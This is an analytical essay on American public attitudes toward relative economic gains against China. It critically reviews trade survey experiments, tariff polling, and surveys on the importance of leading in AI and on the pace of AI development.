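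The aversion to falling behind also varies within the United States. Lobo and Brutger (2025), in *Fairness According to Whom?*, argue that Black Americans worry less about falling behind and think of fairness as equality, because they have not had the same social and economic privileges as white Americans. In their national survey experiment, Black respondents were more favourable to deals that benefit both countries, which supported this argument. A single poll figure for "Americans" therefore averages over people who judge the same split by different standards.

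### Being overtaken

People may object to a deal because of where the two countries are heading, as well as because of what each gains from it. *Power Transitions and International Economic Cooperation* (Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger, 2022) reports parallel experiments with 1,900 Americans and 2,494 Chinese respondents, run in online Ipsos surveys in the winter of 2020–21. All respondents read that their government was considering a trade agreement with another country.

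A comparison group read nothing more. Two other groups each saw a chart of national income up to 2030, in which their own country either pulled further ahead of an unnamed partner or fell behind it. The last group saw a chart that named the rival and showed China overtaking the United States. This was a forecast of decline for American respondents and of success for Chinese respondents. Everyone then rated the agreement from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

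| Forecast | Average, US | In favour, US | Average, China | In favour, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 64% | 0.90 | 78% |
| Own country rising, partner unnamed | 0.70 | 64% | 0.90 | 76% |
| Own country declining, partner unnamed | 0.42 | 54% | 0.74 | 69% |
| China overtaking the United States | 0.10 | 41% | 0.65 | 61% |

Nguyen and colleagues describe the drops as 43% and 86% in the United States and 18% and 28% in China. (The 43% comes from rounded averages; the unrounded figure is about 41%.) These percentages make the changes look larger than they were, because zero on this scale is the neutral midpoint. If the same answers were numbered from 1 to 5, the 86% drop would be about 17%. The shares for and against are easier to interpret. When the forecast showed China overtaking the United States, American support for the agreement fell by 23 percentage points and opposition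 rose from 8% to 27%. These shares exclude the 27% of Americans and 8% of Chinese respondents who answered "don't know".

A forecast of rising power had no effect in either country. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people already assumed their country would do well, and that they react more strongly to losses than to gains.

The forecast of decline turned Americans against an agreement with the country that was overtaking them, but not against trade in general. When Nguyen and colleagues asked whether the United States should trade more or less with other countries, respondents who had seen the forecast were no more hostile to trade than the comparison group.

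#### How much of the drop is about China?

The American group that saw China's name also saw a decline, so its drop of 0.61 points combines two effects. The decline alone, with an unnamed partner, produced a drop of 0.29 points. Naming China added a further 0.32, which is more than four times its standard error. If the two effects add up, fear of decline explains about half of the drop, and something about China explains the rest.

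Chinese respondents who read that their country was winning against a named rival were 0.25 points less supportive than those who read about a rise against an unnamed partner. Fear of decline can't explain this. Naming the rival reduced support by about a third of a standard deviation in both countries. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to tensions between the two governments and to leaders who played up suspicion of the other side.

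The experiment had no group that read China's name without a forecast, and no group that read a forecast of the United States pulling ahead of China. Nguyen and colleagues left out the second group because they thought that scenario unrealistic. Without these groups, the experiment can't show whether Americans would accept an agreement with a China that was falling behind.

The forecast that named China lowered support by about 0.9 points among Republicans and about 0.3 among Democrats. People without a party reacted much as Republicans did. Americans in counties with high imports from China reacted strongly, but so did those in counties with low imports, which suggests that personal exposure to Chinese competition explains only part of the reaction.

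#### What the mediation analysis can show

Nguyen and colleagues wanted to know why the forecast of decline lowered support. Right after the forecast, they asked respondents whether their country would gain or lose from the international order over the next ten years. They then used causal mediation analysis to estimate how much of the forecast's effect came from changing this expectation.

The researchers compared people who saw their country rise relative to an unnamed partner with people who saw it decline. Expectations accounted for 97% of the difference in support in the United States and 63% in China. This suggests that Americans who saw their country decline turned against the agreement because they expected to lose from the international order.

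The main weakness is that Nguyen and colleagues assigned the forecasts at random but not the expectations. Pessimistic people may both expect the country to lose and dislike trade agreements, and the analysis would then wrongly attribute the effect of pessimism to expectations. The method assumes that no such hidden cause exists. Nguyen and colleagues checked how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn their result, and judged the result robust. Asking about losses just before asking about the agreement may also have led respondents to connect the two.

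Expectations do not explain the effect of naming the rival. American expectations fell by 0.84 points when an unnamed partner overtook the United States and by 0.88 when China did, yet support for the agreement fell twice as far with China. In China, the forecast of overtaking the United States made people more optimistic about their country's future but less willing to sign an agreement. People must have had a separate reason for distrusting the named rival.

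People can also expect to lose and still have a k of zero. Someone who cares only about how well Americans live may reasonably fear that a weaker United States will have to accept worse terms in future. This is close to Powell's argument that concern about relative gains comes from a state's circumstances, so the concern could fade if those circumstances changed.

### Fear of what China would do with its gains

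International-relations scholars call the effect of a trading partner's new wealth on a country's own safety a security externality. The effect is helpful when the partner is an ally and harmful when the partner is an adversary. In a 2022 article on geopolitics and trade, Allison Carnegie and Nikhar Gaikwad studied how such considerations shape public opinion. Nguyen and colleagues cite the article in arguing that Americans and Chinese can keep supporting trade in general while becoming more sceptical of trade with each other.

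Security concerns pose the same difficulty for surveys as zero-sum beliefs. A person who thinks each unit of Chinese gain makes Americans 0.3 units less safe makes the same choices as someone with a k of about 0.43, but for a different reason, and different things would change her mind. She should object less to a deal that gives China cheaper food than to one that gives it advanced chips, even if the gains are worth the same. Someone who just wants to stay ahead economically should care only about the size of the gain.

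The reaction to rich enemies that Herrmann and his colleagues found could come from fear of weapons or from plain dislike. Nguyen and colleagues expect that Americans would react badly even to being overtaken by a friendly country such as the United Kingdom, which would mean that they fear more than war. But their experiment did not name an ally, and after pilot studies they dropped a version with forecasts of military spending to keep the remaining groups large. An experiment that varied both whether the country catching up was an ally or an adversary and whether it was catching up in income or in arms would separate fear of attack from fear of losing first place.

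### A deal that keeps the gap as it is

If the United States starts at 100 and China at 70, and a deal adds 3 to each, the United States is still 30 ahead. In Grieco's formula, V and W are then equal, so k multiplies zero and the deal is worth 3 however much someone cares about relative gains. Strong opposition to such a deal in a survey would therefore reflect something other than a simple wish for the larger gain.

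The motives should lead to different answers, some of which depend on who is ahead at the start. These are predictions, since none of the experiments above offered a deal that preserved a stated gap.

| Motive | If the United States is ahead | If China is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to Americans | Accept, because Americans gain | Accept, for the same reason |
| Social dominance | Accept, but prefer a policy that hurts China | Resent a deal that leaves China on top |
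| Zero-sum belief | Doubt that Americans really gain | Doubt that Americans really gain |
| Fairness as equal shares | Accept | Accept |
| Fear of being overtaken | Accept, because the deal stops China catching up | Divided, because the deal stops the slide but makes second place permanent |
| Fear for security | Depends on what China can build with its gain | More reluctant, for the same reason |

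Of these motives, such a deal could do most to calm the fear of being overtaken. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, removing the forecast of decline would raise American support by about 0.3 points, but the penalty for naming China would remain. If the two effects are independent, average support would be about 0.4, compared with 0.10 among Americans when China was overtaking them and 0.71 in the group without a forecast.

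Someone who fears for security may still refuse a deal that raises both countries' incomes by the same amount, because China could become more of a threat even if the gap stayed the same. China would have 73 to spend instead of 70, and the ratio of American to Chinese income would fall slightly, from 1.43 to 1.41. The same person might welcome a deal that limited both countries' capabilities instead, provided she trusted China to comply.

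People's views of a deal with China also depend heavily on whether they think their own country is ahead or behind. An American who believes that China already leads, as some do about AI, would see a deal that preserves the gap as an agreement to stay behind, while one who believes the US leads would see it as a way to lock in that lead.

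## What Americans will pay to limit China

In the 2018 trade experiment, Americans gained under every policy, even the one that hurt China. Real attempts to hold China back usually cost Americans something. Tariffs raise prices, and decoupling (deliberately reducing economic ties) takes customers away from American exporters. Several pollsters have mentioned such costs in their questions, but few have said how large they would be.

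### Higher prices

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a research organisation that has polled Americans on foreign policy for about 50 years, asks whether the United States should significantly reduce trade with China even if consumers pay more. In 2021, 57% said it should. The Council's *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (2025) reports that the share had fallen to 34% in July 2025, in a representative sample of 2,148 adults. Its *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* (2026) reports 34% again in spring 2026.

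| Would cut trade with China even if consumers pay more | 2021 | July 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 57% | 34% | 34% |
| Republicans | 77% | 57% | 59% |
| Independents | 56% | 28% | 28% |
| Democrats | 44% | 17% | 21% |

About a third of Americans, and most Republicans, say they would pay something, but they could have ten dollars a year in mind or a thousand. People who say no may object to the price, or they may just want to trade with China. To find out how much the price matters, the Council would have to ask two random halves of its sample the same question and mention the cost to only one half.

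Technology is an exception to the general reluctance. In 2025, 68% of Americans, including 56% of Democrats, wanted to ban American companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China. The ban may be popular because it doesn't visibly raise anyone's shopping bill, or because it withholds goods that could make China more dangerous.

In the spring of 2026, 72% of Americans said that tariffs on Chinese goods had been bad for the Chinese economy, and 66% said they had been bad for the American one. Only 38% favoured raising the tariffs, down from 55% in the autumn of 2024. This is some evidence that hurting China was not most people's main aim.

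Republicans were much keener, with 74% in favour of higher tariffs. But 64% of them also thought the tariffs had been good for the US economy, so most may not have thought they were making a sacrifice. On these figures, between 10% and 36% of Republicans wanted higher tariffs without believing that tariffs had helped the economy. However, 54% said the tariffs had made the cost of living worse, so at least 28% wanted higher tariffs despite believing this (give or take several points, since the sample of Republicans is small). Many of them probably thought the jobs were worth it.

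Some supporters of tariffs may not think that Americans bear the cost. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Before the Midterms* (2026) reports that a plurality of Americans think tariffs raise prices, but that the public remains split on who pays them. People who believe that Chinese firms pay can support tariffs without expecting to lose money themselves.

### The turn towards engagement

The Council also asks respondents to choose whether the United States should undertake friendly cooperation and engagement with China or actively work to limit the growth of its power. In 2025, 53% chose engagement, up from 40% a year earlier, and 44% chose limiting China. Support for engagement rose most among Democrats, from 47% to 66%, compared with 33% support among Republicans in 2025. The gap between the parties was the widest since the Council first asked the question in 2006.

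*As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) reports that Americans in the 2026 survey preferred engagement with China to limiting it by 57% to 40%. Among Republicans, 63% of those who identify with Trump's MAGA movement wanted to limit China, while 57% of the others preferred engagement. Republicans were similarly divided in spring polling, where 66% of MAGA Republicans and 47% of other Republicans were willing to cut trade even at a cost to consumers.

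The Council offers several reasons for the change in 2025. Democrats may have been comfortable with competition under Joe Biden but disliked Trump's version. Democrats and independents were also more worried about problems at home, and higher tariffs had made the cost of confrontation easier to see. The polls can't separate these reasons because the change of president and the higher tariffs came within months of each other. *Are Americans really warming to China?* (2026), an opinion piece in The Business Times, leans towards the last reason and describes the mood as fatigue with the costs of confrontation.

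Republican support for engagement rose by 10 points between 2025 and 2026, according to Exame's *57% dos americanos defendem cooperação e diálogo com a China, aponta pesquisa* (2026), a Brazilian report on the survey. Dislike of Trump is unlikely to explain the rise, but some Republicans may have been following Trump, who had turned towards dealmaking with Xi Jinping by then.

The forced choice also exaggerates the division. When the Chicago Council on Global Affairs offered a mixed option, 60% of Americans favoured cooperating with China when possible and limiting its influence when necessary (*Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do*).

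### Lost jobs

In May 2025, Third Way, a Washington think tank that advises Democrats and promotes clean energy, polled 800 registered voters with the polling firm Impact Research and asked about a tradeoff between jobs and limiting China. Sagatelova and Becker (2025), in *Shifting into High Gear*, conclude that Americans want concrete benefits at home rather than simply to "beat China".

The answers to one of their own questions point the other way. They asked about a local factory that would close, with its jobs lost, unless a Chinese company bought it. Most respondents preferred to let it close. When the buyer was German, 67% approved of the sale.

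This is a clear case of people turning down an American gain because of who else would benefit. Dislike of foreign owners in general can't explain it, given the answer about Germany. But respondents may have had reasons other than relative gains, such as worries about security or an expectation that a Chinese owner would take the technology and shut the plant later. The sacrifice was also easy to recommend, because the factory was imaginary and the respondents wouldn't lose their own jobs.

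Voters also care about relative gains when they consider cooperation. When asked about working with a Chinese company, the largest group said the top priority should be that more jobs and revenue stay in the United States than go to China. Sagatelova and Becker reasonably take this as a sign that Americans aren't punitive, but wanting the larger share is still a concern with relative gains.

Their finding that voters prefer trade agreements to tariffs by 40 points needs more caution, because the agreement option included a promise to prioritise benefits for US citizens and protect American intellectual property, and the tariff option did not.

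In Third Way's poll of 1,000 voters in May 2026, 69% wanted the government to work with China where interests align rather than try to stop it at every turn. Sagatelova and Guha (2026), in *Americans Want to Outperform China, Not Fight It*, say this is more than double the share who said something similar three years earlier. But even a fairly hawkish voter could reject trying to stop China at every turn. Voters' top issues were jobs, supply chains and intellectual property, well ahead of military alliances in Asia. Both memos advise Democrats on how to talk about China, so Third Way has an interest in finding a message that works for them.

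### Losses in dollars

*Will Republican Voters Punish Trump for a Trade War with China?* (Gadarian and McDowell 2019) reports a vignette experiment that put numbers on the losses from a trade war. In the autumn of 2018, 576 respondents to a national academic survey read that a bipartisan group in Congress was considering sanctions against a country for unfair trade practices, and that the country would retaliate, starting a trade war. Each respondent read about China, Canada or Mexico and saw one of three forecasts of lost exports. They then rated the sanctions from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support).

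The table shows the forecasts for China and what each is worth under Grieco's formula, in billions of dollars.

| Lost US exports | Lost Chinese exports | Value under Grieco | Value if k = 0 | Value if k = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | $5 billion | −25 − 20k | −25 | −33 |
| $50 billion | $50 billion | −50 | −50 | −50 |
| $100 billion | $500 billion | −100 + 400k | −100 | 60 |

The last forecast is a larger version of policy C, in which the United States loses 1 and China loses 5. People who care only about American losses should like it least, but under the formula anyone with a k above about 0.18 prefers it to the first forecast.

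Republicans rated the sanctions 0.72 points higher when the United States would lose $100 billion and China $500 billion than when the losses were $25 billion and $5 billion, a statistically significant difference. The larger American loss is about $300 per person and the smaller about $75. Democrats opposed the sanctions, and the size and split of the losses made no significant difference to their ratings. Their average rating across the three countries was 1.8, against 3.8 for Republicans.

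Dislike of being behind, which fits the 2018 experiment by Yeung and Quek, can't easily explain this result alone. A person who gets no pleasure from being ahead would have to weigh each dollar of shortfall almost four times as heavily as a dollar of American loss to prefer the third forecast to the first. The experiment therefore looks like evidence that Republicans want to beat China even at a cost.

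But a belief about trade could produce the same answers. The forecasts described exports, and many people think that fewer Chinese imports mean more work for American factories. Suppose a respondent has a k of zero but expects American producers to gain 20 cents for every dollar of Chinese goods that no longer arrives. She values the first forecast at −25 + 1 = −24 and the third at −100 + 100 = 0, so she prefers the third. She would do so for any expected gain above about 15 cents per dollar. Stating the total change in American incomes would have ruled out this explanation.

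The groups were also small. The 576 people were split across nine versions, or about 64 per version, including perhaps 20 to 25 Republicans. The true difference could be anywhere from slight to nearly twice the estimate.

Yeung and Quek had found a few months earlier that larger Chinese losses lowered support for import limits, though less so among Republicans. The results could differ because Yeung and Quek's scenario described the welfare of Chinese citizens, whereas Gadarian and McDowell's described exports from a country that had broken the rules. People probably find it easier to punish a cheating country than to make its citizens poorer.

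### Why people backed the 2018 trade war

*Instinctive Commercial Peace Theorists?* (Bulman, 2022) reviews five explanations for public support for the 2018 tariffs. Each implies a different reaction to rising costs. The last column is inferred from the motive and is not a finding.

| Explanation | What a supporter thinks | When a cost should change her mind |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Tariffs protect my job | When her own bills outgrow the benefit |
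| Concern for the national economy | Tariffs bring back American industry | When the country as a whole is losing |
| Hostility to the partner | I don't want to deal with China | Only when the cost is high |
| Reciprocity | China cheats, and tariffs will make it stop | When a fairer deal looks unlikely |
| Party loyalty | My president says tariffs work | When her party's leaders change position |

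Self-interest seems to have mattered least in Americans' reaction to China's retaliatory tariffs. *Political Costs of Trade War Tariffs* compares survey answers from before and after Beijing announced them in June 2018. Support for Trump and his trade policy fell significantly right after the announcement. People worried mainly about the national economy, and their worries had little to do with their own finances or their area's exposure to the tariffs. So at least some Americans withdrew their support once the cost became concrete, even if others would pay it.

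Bulman surveyed a representative sample of 1,016 Americans and another 1,015 on Mechanical Turk. According to a summary on the website China Focus, the tariffs' early supporters were people who thought the trade war was good for the economy, nationalists and people with an unfavourable view of China, people who thought China traded unfairly, and Trump voters. These groups overlap heavily, so it is hard to tell how much each motive mattered. A Trump voter may also have decided that tariffs were good for the economy because Trump said so. The summary treats the belief that the trade war was good for the economy as self-interest, although it could equally be concern for the country.

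Americans could be hostile to China and still support trade with it. Jin, Dorius and Xie found in *Americans' Attitudes toward the US–China Trade War* that 76% of American adults supported trade with China. More than 40% supported trade and opposed the trade war, and a slightly smaller group supported both trade and the trade war.

Supporting both makes sense if tariffs are a bargaining tool. Gadarian and McDowell quote Pat Toomey, then a Republican senator, who admitted that the tariffs hurt farmers but thought a good deal with China might make them "worth the price". A voter who agrees with him accepts a loss now for a larger American gain later, so that voter's k can be zero. Many Republicans seem to think this way. In the Council's 2026 figures, 74% of them wanted higher tariffs and 70% would support a deal that lowered tariffs if China bought more American farm goods, so at least 44%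 held both views.

#### Fear of war

Security concerns can also turn people against the tariffs. Bulman asked respondents how their support had changed between 2018 and late 2021. Those who feared a conflict with China or thought a new Cold War had begun were more likely to report turning against the tariffs. Bulman calls them instinctive believers in the "commercial peace", the theory that countries that trade are less likely to fight.

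He then had some of the Mechanical Turk respondents read a short statement of that theory. Reading it lowered support for the trade war overall but had no effect on those already worried about security, perhaps because they already believed it. The experiment is better evidence than the changes respondents reported, because those reports relied on remembering what they had thought three years earlier, which people do badly.

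Fear of a richer China can make people resist its gains, but in Bulman's data fear of war makes some people less willing to hold China back, because they count a higher risk of war among the costs.

### When information about costs backfires

If supporters of import limits underestimate the cost, telling them about it might change their minds. Alfaro, Chen and Chor (2026), in *Can Evidence-Based Information Shift Preferences Towards Trade Policy?*, tested this idea in surveys of about 18,000 Americans between 2018 and 2022. One group read nothing about trade. Other groups each spent about half a minute on a chart and three or four sentences of economic research. One of them read that imports from China had reduced manufacturing jobs. Another read that these imports had moved American work into services and raised the total number of jobs, and another that they had come with lower prices.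 From 2020, a further group read that the recent tariffs had raised prices and were costing Americans $1.4 billion a month in real income (about $4 per person).

Everyone then answered questions about trade policy. The table shows how far each group differed from the group that read nothing, in percentage points.

| Text | Wants more limits on imports | Puts import limits among top three of eight policies | Says trade has been good for most Americans |
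|---|---|---|---|
| Imports cost factory jobs | +8.1 | +4.6 | −24.8 |
| Imports raised total jobs | +1.6 (not significant) | +1.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |
| Imports lowered prices | +5.5 | +4.0 | −5.8 |
| Tariffs raised prices | +3.5 | +3.0 | −16.4 |

The texts about lower prices and costly tariffs made people *more* protectionist, which is the backfire effect. The text about job gains had a weaker effect, significant only on an index of all five policy questions and on one of the questions, a choice between higher tariffs and higher taxes on top earners. On the index, the three pro-trade texts moved people toward protectionism by a small amount, 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations, which is between a third and a half of the effect of the text about lost factory jobs. The shifts were mostly in answers about import limits, and support for free-trade agreements hardly changed.

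The result held in every round of surveys, and also when the researchers removed the word "China" or "cheaper" from the text about prices. Respondents could generally remember whether they had read about jobs or prices. They weren't trying to please the researchers, since that would have made them friendlier to trade. But the text about tariffs, which described the harm done by restricting trade, gave people a much lower opinion of trade itself. Perhaps some of them remembered only that trade with China was in trouble.

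Alfaro and colleagues trace the backfire to two groups. People who spent little time on the text seem to have reacted to its subject, which reminded them of existing worries about jobs and China, rather than to its argument. Attentive Republicans held their party's position more firmly after reading evidence against it. Attentive Democrats moved away from protectionism, so the texts widened the gap between the parties by about a third.

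Their evidence for the worries comes partly from asking people who chose import limits for their reasons. The two highest-scoring reasons were competition for American jobs and imports from countries such as China, while "not persuaded" by the information scored among the lowest. People who had read nothing gave the same two main reasons, so the answers show what protectionists are thinking about but not that the texts prompted those thoughts. The researchers also did not assign attention or party at random, and Alfaro, Chen and Chor (2023), an earlier version of the paper, attributed the effect mainly to Republicans. The evidence that the texts backfired is therefore stronger than the evidence for why they did.

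The surveys ended in 2022, three years before tariffs on Chinese goods briefly reached 145%. The later polls suggest that paying more at the shop matters more to voters than reading that tariffs cost $1.4 billion a month.

Longer explanations may also work better than short ones. Alfaro and colleagues contrast their result with a study by the economist Stefanie Stantcheva, who showed people educational videos about trade. The video explaining how trade increases efficiency raised support for trade. That video used an imaginary country, which gave viewers less reason to think about China or their own party.

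## How important Americans think it is to lead in AI

Several pollsters have asked Americans how much they want their country to lead the world in AI, usually without mentioning what it would have to give up to do so. The share who call leading important ranges from 43% to 79%, but most of that gap comes from differences in how the answers are counted.

### Three surveys about leadership

In spring 2025, the research organisation RAND surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans (*Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 2025). Respondents rated the importance of US world leadership in developing and using AI from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). 72% gave a rating of 6 or higher, and 37% gave a 10. RAND also asked how concerned people would be if China became the leader. Again 72% chose 6 or higher, and 38% chose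 10.

RAND's table for the first rating is easy to misread because its rows are numbered 1 to 11, while the scores run from 0 to 10. The 85% of respondents in rows 6 to 11 therefore gave scores of 5 or higher, and the 37% in row 11 gave a 10. The average score is about 7.3, with 13% at the midpoint of 5 and 15% below it.

At about the same time, Gallup surveyed Americans with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that promotes American competitiveness in AI. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 79% said it was important for the US to have more advanced AI technology than other countries. Yet 80% of all respondents wanted the government to keep its safety and data-security rules "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". Only 9% wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant reducing the rules,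 and 11% were unsure. Support for keeping the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents.

The lowest figure comes from Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). In its June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the US to be the world leader in developing AI, and 22% said it was not too or not at all important.

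### Why the shares differ

Pew's 43% combines the 22% who said "extremely important" and the 21% who said "very important." The most common answer in Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) was "somewhat important," at 34%, while 13% said "not too important" and 9% "not at all important." Including "somewhat important" brings the total to 77%, about the same as Gallup's 79%.

Gallup's figure combines "very important" with a weaker answer. Among Gallup's 3,128 respondents, 26% of those under 30 said "very important", as did 40% of those in their thirties, 55% of those aged 40 to 64 and 64% of those 65 and over (Uchida 2025, *Key takeaways on Americans' use and knowledge of and trust in AI*). Weighting these shares by the approximate size of each age group gives about 49% overall.

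RAND's cut-off at 6 is also generous, since it includes people just one point above the middle of the scale. Counting only ratings of 9 and 10 gives 44%.

| Survey | Strong answers only | Weaker answers included |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | 44% (9 or 10) | 72% (6 or higher) |
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | about 49% (very important) | 79% |
| Pew, June 2026 | 43% (extremely or very important) | 77% (adding somewhat important) |

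By this count, a little under half of Americans feel strongly about leading in AI, and about three-quarters attach at least some importance to it. The match is inexact because it is unclear which number on RAND's scale corresponds to "very important". If 8 also counts, the share of RAND respondents who feel strongly rises to 56%.

The same thing happens with questions about science in general. Research!America, a group that campaigns for medical research, regularly asks how important it is for the US to be a global leader in science and technology. In 2026, 54% said very important and 38% said somewhat important, so the share who consider it important is 54% or 92%, depending on whether the second group is counted. Counting both groups also changes the trend. Between 2022 and 2026, the "very important" share fell by 7 points, while the combined share rose by 3.

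Research!America's scale has no middle option apart from "not sure". Lukewarm respondents must call leadership either somewhat important or not very important, and few people want to tell an interviewer that they don't mind their country falling behind. On Pew's five-point scale, "somewhat important" is the middle option and a convenient choice for people with no strong view, so it is up to the reader whether to count it as support.

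Many people may have no view on how important it is to lead in AI. Pew Research Center's (2026) questionnaire let respondents answer "not sure" when asked whether the US or China was more advanced, and a third did. Online respondents had no such option when asked about the importance of leading. In a Chicago Council survey from June 2025, 41% said they didn't know enough to say whether the federal government should invest more or less in technologies such as AI (Smeltz and El Baz, *Americans Favor Greater AI and Quantum Regulation*). Some of the 34% who gave Pew a middle answer on the importance of leading would probably have chosen a similar option if they had been offered one.

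The survey date seems to matter less. Pew's 77% is close to Gallup's 79%, even though Americans became less optimistic about AI between the two surveys. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) found that optimism about its effect on the economy, productivity and jobs declined between 2025 and 2026. Either this decline hardly affected the wish to lead, or the difference in wording hid a fall. Gallup asked about having "more advanced" AI than other countries, whereas Pew asked about being the world's leader.

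#### Concern about a rival's lead

Wording affects answers more when questions ask about other countries winning. Verasight polled 1,509 adults in the summer of 2025 for *A majority worry about other nations winning the AI race*. It found that 33% were very or extremely concerned about foreign nations winning the AI race, 27% were somewhat concerned, 30% were not concerned at all, and 11% were unfamiliar with the topic. RAND's 72% from a few months earlier looks much higher.

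RAND asked people to imagine that China had already become the leader. Verasight asked about people's current concern and referred to "foreign nations", which include allies. Someone who would hate to see China in the lead but thinks it unlikely could score high on RAND's question and low on Verasight's. Verasight's "somewhat concerned" also covers people who might have given RAND a 6 or a 7. Because of these differences, we can't tell from the gap how much of the concern is about China in particular.

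### Who wants the lead, and who thinks China has it

In Pew's survey, 36% said China was more advanced than the US in developing AI, 12% said the US was more advanced, and 18% thought the two were about equal. So for many Americans, "leading" would mean overtaking China. In Gallup's survey, 22% thought the US was falling behind other countries, and 12% thought it was moving ahead. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) reports that 15% were confident that the US would have the most advanced AI in a decade.

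Group differences in Pew Research Center's figures suggest that people who think China is ahead care less about leading in AI. The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues might lead one to expect the opposite, since a forecast of China overtaking the US made Americans much less willing to trade with China.

| Group | Say leading is extremely or very important | Say China is more advanced |
|---|---|---|
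| Republicans | 54% | 30% |
| Democrats | 34% | 43% |
| Men | 50% | 31% |
| Women | 36% | 41% |

Democrats and women are more likely to think that China is ahead and less likely to mind. This does not show that people are indifferent to being behind, because within each group, those who think China leads may still be the most worried. Only a breakdown of individual answers could show whether they are. Party loyalty could also produce the pattern, since Donald Trump's supporters hear from him both that America is strong and that it must dominate AI.

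The age gap is larger than the gap between the parties. Among adults under 30, 26% called leading in AI extremely or very important, compared with 56% of those aged 65 and over. Younger people use AI more, so lack of interest in the technology probably isn't the reason. Memories of the Cold War may lead older Americans to see technology as a contest between states, but none of these surveys tests that.

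### Does knowing AI make people want to lead?

RAND asked respondents how familiar they were with AI applications such as self-driving cars, ChatGPT and its Chinese rival DeepSeek. After adjusting for sex, education and age, it found that people who were more familiar with AI attached more importance to American leadership but were no more or less worried about Chinese leadership. RAND concluded that many Americans want the lead to seize the opportunities of a new technology, and that their worry about China comes from a broader sense of competition with the country rather than from fear of AI.

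Both conclusions go further than the data support. RAND describes a slight rise in concern about China among people who know AI better, so the contrast is between a clear slope and a weak one. RAND doesn't say whether the two differ significantly. Its adjustments also leave out interest in the news and party, which made a 20-point difference in Pew's survey. People who follow politics closely are more likely to have heard of DeepSeek and to have heard the White House call AI a race.

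The adjustment for age, at least, was necessary, because age would otherwise have hidden some of the link between familiarity with AI and the wish to lead. In the Chicago Council survey, 76% of the youngest generation were familiar with AI, compared with 47% of baby boomers, but older people care more about leading.

In the same Chicago Council survey, people familiar with AI were 3 to 7 points more likely than the public as a whole to rate each of five benefits of advanced technology, such as better diagnosis of diseases, as very important. This fits RAND's idea that they see opportunities. But they were also 2 to 7 points more likely to call each of five threats critical, although Smeltz and El Baz write that familiarity has little effect on how people rate the most serious threats. People who know AI may simply think that everything about it matters more, which would lead them to rate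 leadership higher whether or not they had opportunities in mind.

The second conclusion is weak for a different reason, which is that familiarity with chatbots is a poor measure of fear of AI. A person can fear Chinese AI weapons without ever having used ChatGPT. A pollster could find out what lies behind the concern by randomly varying which technology respondents are asked about. If people minded China leading in batteries as much as in AI, their concern would be about China in general.

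### Too fast, but compared with what?

Americans are more cautious when asked about the pace of AI. The AP-NORC Center, a joint venture of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, polled 2,140 adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the US was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. A quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. In an Economist/YouGov poll in May, 71% had said "too fast", according to *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (Tech Newsday, 2026).

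A question with no middle option produces a higher figure. In Axios' *Americans to business*, a report on a 2025 Harris poll, 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% wanted speed, even if that meant mistakes. People who thought the pace was fine had to choose one or the other. Splitting the quarter of AP-NORC's respondents who were satisfied with the pace evenly between "too fast" and "too slow" would raise its 64% to about 77% without anyone changing their mind. The two questions differ, so the exact match is a coincidence, but the calculation shows how much leaving out a middle option can raise the figure.

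AP-NORC also asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About 8 in 10 adults rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about as many gave protecting workers that rating, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with countries like China. The share for competition is close to Pew's 43%, which also combines "extremely" and "very" important. Competition ranked last of the six goals the newspaper reported, although Republicans rated it higher than Democrats did.

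Asking people to rate several goals on the same scale is more informative than asking about one, because it shows that human control has roughly 30 points more support than competition. But respondents don't have to choose between the goals. If 8 in 10 adults rate control highly and nearly half rate competition highly, at least a fifth to a quarter rate both highly, and AP-NORC's figures don't show which goal those people would give up.

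Some people who answer "too fast" may want the US to slow down whatever China does, and others only if China slows down too. Others may be thinking of jobs or data centres rather than China. The answer therefore doesn't mean that people would let China pull ahead.

### Wanting the lead without a price

Gallup found that 79% of respondents want the US to have more advanced AI than other countries and 80% would keep safety rules even if they slowed development, so at least 59% gave both answers. Some of them may believe that careful development would win the race anyway, while others would give up the lead or the rules if they had to choose. Gallup's safety question mentioned slower development but not other countries, so it doesn't show how many people hold each view. When pollsters do present falling behind as a consequence of caution, results range from 2 in 10 voters preferring speed in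 Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* to an even split in a Politico poll that Goddard (2026) summarises in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*.

People can also want the US to lead in AI while disliking the technology. In October 2026, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In a Fox News poll that spring, US competitiveness with other countries was the only area where more voters thought AI helped than hurt (38% to 32%). People who hold both views may want the lead mainly to keep another country from having it.

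Answers to Gallup's questions about weapons suggest such a defensive motive. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 39% supported the US developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it. When Gallup asked people to suppose that other countries had developed them first, 53% were in favour and 32% against. People who support these weapons only once others have them want to avoid falling behind, which is a weaker aim than getting ahead.

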